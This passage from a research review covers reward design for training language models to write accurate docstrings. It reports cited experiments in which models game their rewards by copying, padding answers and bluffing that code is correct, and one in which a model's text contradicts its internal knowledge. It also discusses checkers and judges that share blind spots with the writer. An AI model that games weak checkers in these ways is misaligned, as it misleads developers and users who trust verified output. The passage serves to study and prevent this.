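| One trivial true claim | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
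| Seven claims, all true | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.82 |

The last row shows a remaining weakness. The docstring with a false claim scores slightly higher than a shorter one that is entirely true. This may be acceptable if the false claim concerns a rarely used option, but not if it says that a command does not modify the user's files.

Models learn to exploit the pass rate. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from passages of text and rewarded the share of sentences that the passages supported. They also tried two common safeguards, penalties for drifting from the original model and for copying. The results below are for a model with nine billion parameters. "Empty" sentences are those that the question alone supports.

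| Training | Supported sentences | Words per answer | Copied text | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 74 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 14 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3% | 60 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 37 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% |

When trained with the reward alone, the model gave very short answers and copied most of them. The score for containing the right answer fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Each penalty reduced some of this behavior, but the model then wrote more empty sentences and refused more questions.

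Rewarding a model for the number of true statements doesn't solve the problem, because the model can pad its answers. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model asked who Leon Wildes is answered that he is an immigration attorney, then added many correct facts about immigration law. When they rewarded both the share and the number of supported claims, both rose, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 36.9% of comparisons. Rewarding the share of supported claims together with relevance gave a better balance. Precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the judge preferred the new answers in 54.4% of comparisons. Documentation checks should likewise measure coverage against a list of questions that readers have, not by the number of true sentences.

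A writer can also score well on the round trip by paraphrasing the code. A model could rebuild `mean_top` almost perfectly from "Sorts xs in place in descending order, takes the first k items and divides their sum by their number." This docstring is accurate and discloses the side effect, but callers still have to work out what happens when `k` is 0 or too large. The same reward favors docstrings that preserve a bug, because describing the corrected behavior would lead to different code.

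Pham and colleagues discouraged copying by rewarding only supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added information beyond the question. They also scored each sentence separately, so that good sentences nearby could not raise a copied sentence's score. Across four models and five question sets, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, while the number of supported ones rose by 46%. The models did not copy or refuse more than before.

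This method would need changes to work for documentation. It detects copying by matching strings of words, so a close paraphrase counts as original. English sentences rarely repeat code word for word, which makes paraphrase the main concern. Training could instead reward sentences that help answer a question about using the function.

Errors are harder to detect when the writer and the checker share a blind spot. If a model misinterprets a program, it may put the error in a docstring and then approve it as the checker. Reinforcement learning makes every error that the checker accepts more likely. BatCoder trains the same model as both writer and reader, so the model could also develop phrases that only it interprets correctly. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model offers some protection against this, but BatCoder left it out because it restricted learning too much. There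 is no evidence that such phrases developed, but nobody appears to have tested the descriptions on a different reader.

### Claims that tests can refute but not confirm

Tests can refute "Does not change xs", but they can't confirm it for every list. A single run that reorders xs is enough to prove "May reorder xs". If training rewards every claim that the tests don't refute, "Does not change xs" is therefore a safe choice for the writer whenever the tests are weak.

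Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar choice. A model reads a Python function and answers that it is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. The reward is *b* for the answer "correct", which nothing checks, and *r* for a working counterexample. A counterexample that doesn't work earns nothing. If the model's counterexamples work with probability *p*, the honest answer about a buggy function earns *p·r* on average, so it pays better than the bluff when

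*p·r* / *b* > 1.

Before this training, *p* was 0.735 for one of the models. With equal rewards of 1, an honest answer would earn 0.735 on average and a bluff would always earn 1. For honesty to earn at least as much as bluffing, *r* would have to be at least 1.36 times *b*. The researchers tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. The model ended up bluffing nearly all the time in most runs clearly below the threshold, but in none above it. Some runs just below the threshold recovered because the model got better at finding counterexamples before it stopped trying.

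Too large a reward for honesty causes the opposite error, where models call correct programs buggy. When *p·r* / *b* was 3, two models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Calling those programs buggy brought no reward, since no counterexample exists, but the models carried over the habit they had learned from buggy programs. A large reward for documented warnings could similarly lead a writer to warn about problems that don't exist.

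In one of the logic-puzzle settings, the researchers also examined the internal state of a model that had learned to bluff. A simple classifier fitted before the training could still extract the right answer from that state, even though the model's text was wrong. The experiment by Ananthula and Kumarappan showed the same mismatch.

### Penalties, other checkers and stated uncertainty

Penalizing refuted claims is an obvious remedy for careless writing. Suppose that a true claim earns 1, a refuted claim costs *c*, and saying nothing earns 0. With a perfect checker, a claim that is true with probability *q* earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*c* on average, so it is worth making only if

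*q* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

With *c* = 9, the writer should include only claims that it is at least 90% sure of.

An imperfect checker weakens this rule. If it has recall *r* and false claims that it misses also earn 1, the average reward is

1 − (1 − *q*) × *r* × (1 + *c*).

With CASCADE's recall of 0.21 and the same penalty, any claim with a probability above about 52% is worth making. A penalty of about 47 would restore the 90% threshold, but only if the checker raised no false alarms. If it wrongly refuted 4% of true claims, the expected reward for a certainly true claim would be 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 47, or about −0.9. The best strategy would then be to write nothing, so a larger penalty can't make up for a checker that misses most errors.

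Using a different model as the checker only partly solves the problem of shared blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge. In the data that Iyengar analyzed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems were each judged correct by at least six of eight models.

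Adding more judges can even make the result worse. Suppose half of the docstrings are false but plausible, and each judge accepts a true docstring with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.6. Then 60% of the docstrings that a single judge accepts are true. A majority of a very large number of such judges would accept everything, so only 50% of the accepted docstrings would be true. Iyengar found that extra judges lowered precision in this way on one set of questions but not on another. Running the program is a more independent check than asking another model, if the expected results come from somewhere else.

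Questions held out of training can show whether a writer has merely learned to satisfy the training questions, as in the experiments by Erata and colleagues. Whole checkers can be held out too. Chen and colleagues evaluated their model with the original, slower version of the fact checker and a stronger judge than the one used in training. But held-out questions won't reveal a gap if they come from the same source as the training questions and ignore the same topics.

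Another approach gives the writer credit for admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q* with each answer and used the reward

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 if the model stated a confidence of 90%, but only 0.04 if it stated 20%. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals

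*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. On questions that required combining several facts, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 after this training, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

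In documentation, a model could express low confidence by writing "probably" or "not tested with an empty list". But the reward trains it to predict the checker's verdict, which may be wrong. A checker with CASCADE's figures accepts 96% of true claims and 79% of false ones. A claim with a 50% chance of being true would pass about 88% of the time, so the model would learn to state 88% confidence.

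Human spot checks can measure such gaps. People should check a random sample of the text the checker accepted, because the errors it misses appear only there. If they find no errors in 100 accepted docstrings, the error rate among all accepted docstrings is probably below 3%. Pham and colleagues had people judge answers to 250 questions, and the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% before training to 24.8% after. The judges checked every kind of sentence, including any that an automatic checker might judge poorly. Chen and colleagues did no human checks because of the cost, citing an earlier estimate of $4 per answer.

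### From text that can be run to text that cannot

Even a perfect automatic reward would cover only part of a manual, because running a program can't confirm what its author intended or why. The hope is that a model trained to describe behavior accurately would also become more careful when describing intentions and reasons.

Training on checkable answers alone doesn't seem to have that effect. Chen and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length with similar models that lacked this training. In long factual answers, the share of supported claims was 38.3% for QwQ-32B and 51.4% for its counterpart. For DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart, the shares were 44.7% and 55.0%. They suspect the cause is reinforcement learning aimed mainly at mathematics and code. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this, and all four are from 2025 or earlier.

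The evidence is mixed on whether training a model to state its confidence accurately carries over to other subjects. Damani and colleagues tested their models on six sets of questions from other subjects. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone, and 0.21 after training with the confidence term. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), however, a model trained on general-knowledge questions with the same kind of confidence term had a gap of 33.3 percentage points on math problems, compared with 32.2 for the untrained model. A different reward, based on how spread out the model's possible answers are, reduced the gap to 3.2 points.

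Research on models' internal states suggests that some transfer is possible. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that simple classifiers trained to recognize true statements in one subject worked well in most others. They failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model says what its user wants to hear. A model writing documentation may do something similar by describing what a programmer asked for instead of what the code does. Classifiers trained on all the subjects together also did well on sycophantic lying, so varied training data may help. But the classifiers read only the model's internal state, and the text it writes can still differ from that state.

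No published experiment appears to have trained a model on checks of its documentation and then measured whether its unchecked statements became more truthful. Researchers could start with statements that can be checked but earn no reward. For example, they could reward a model only for accurate claims about results and errors, and count its false claims about side effects before and after training. Fewer false claims after training would be evidence that accuracy transfers, at least between kinds of behavior. If false claims became more common, the model would have learned which claims don't affect its reward.
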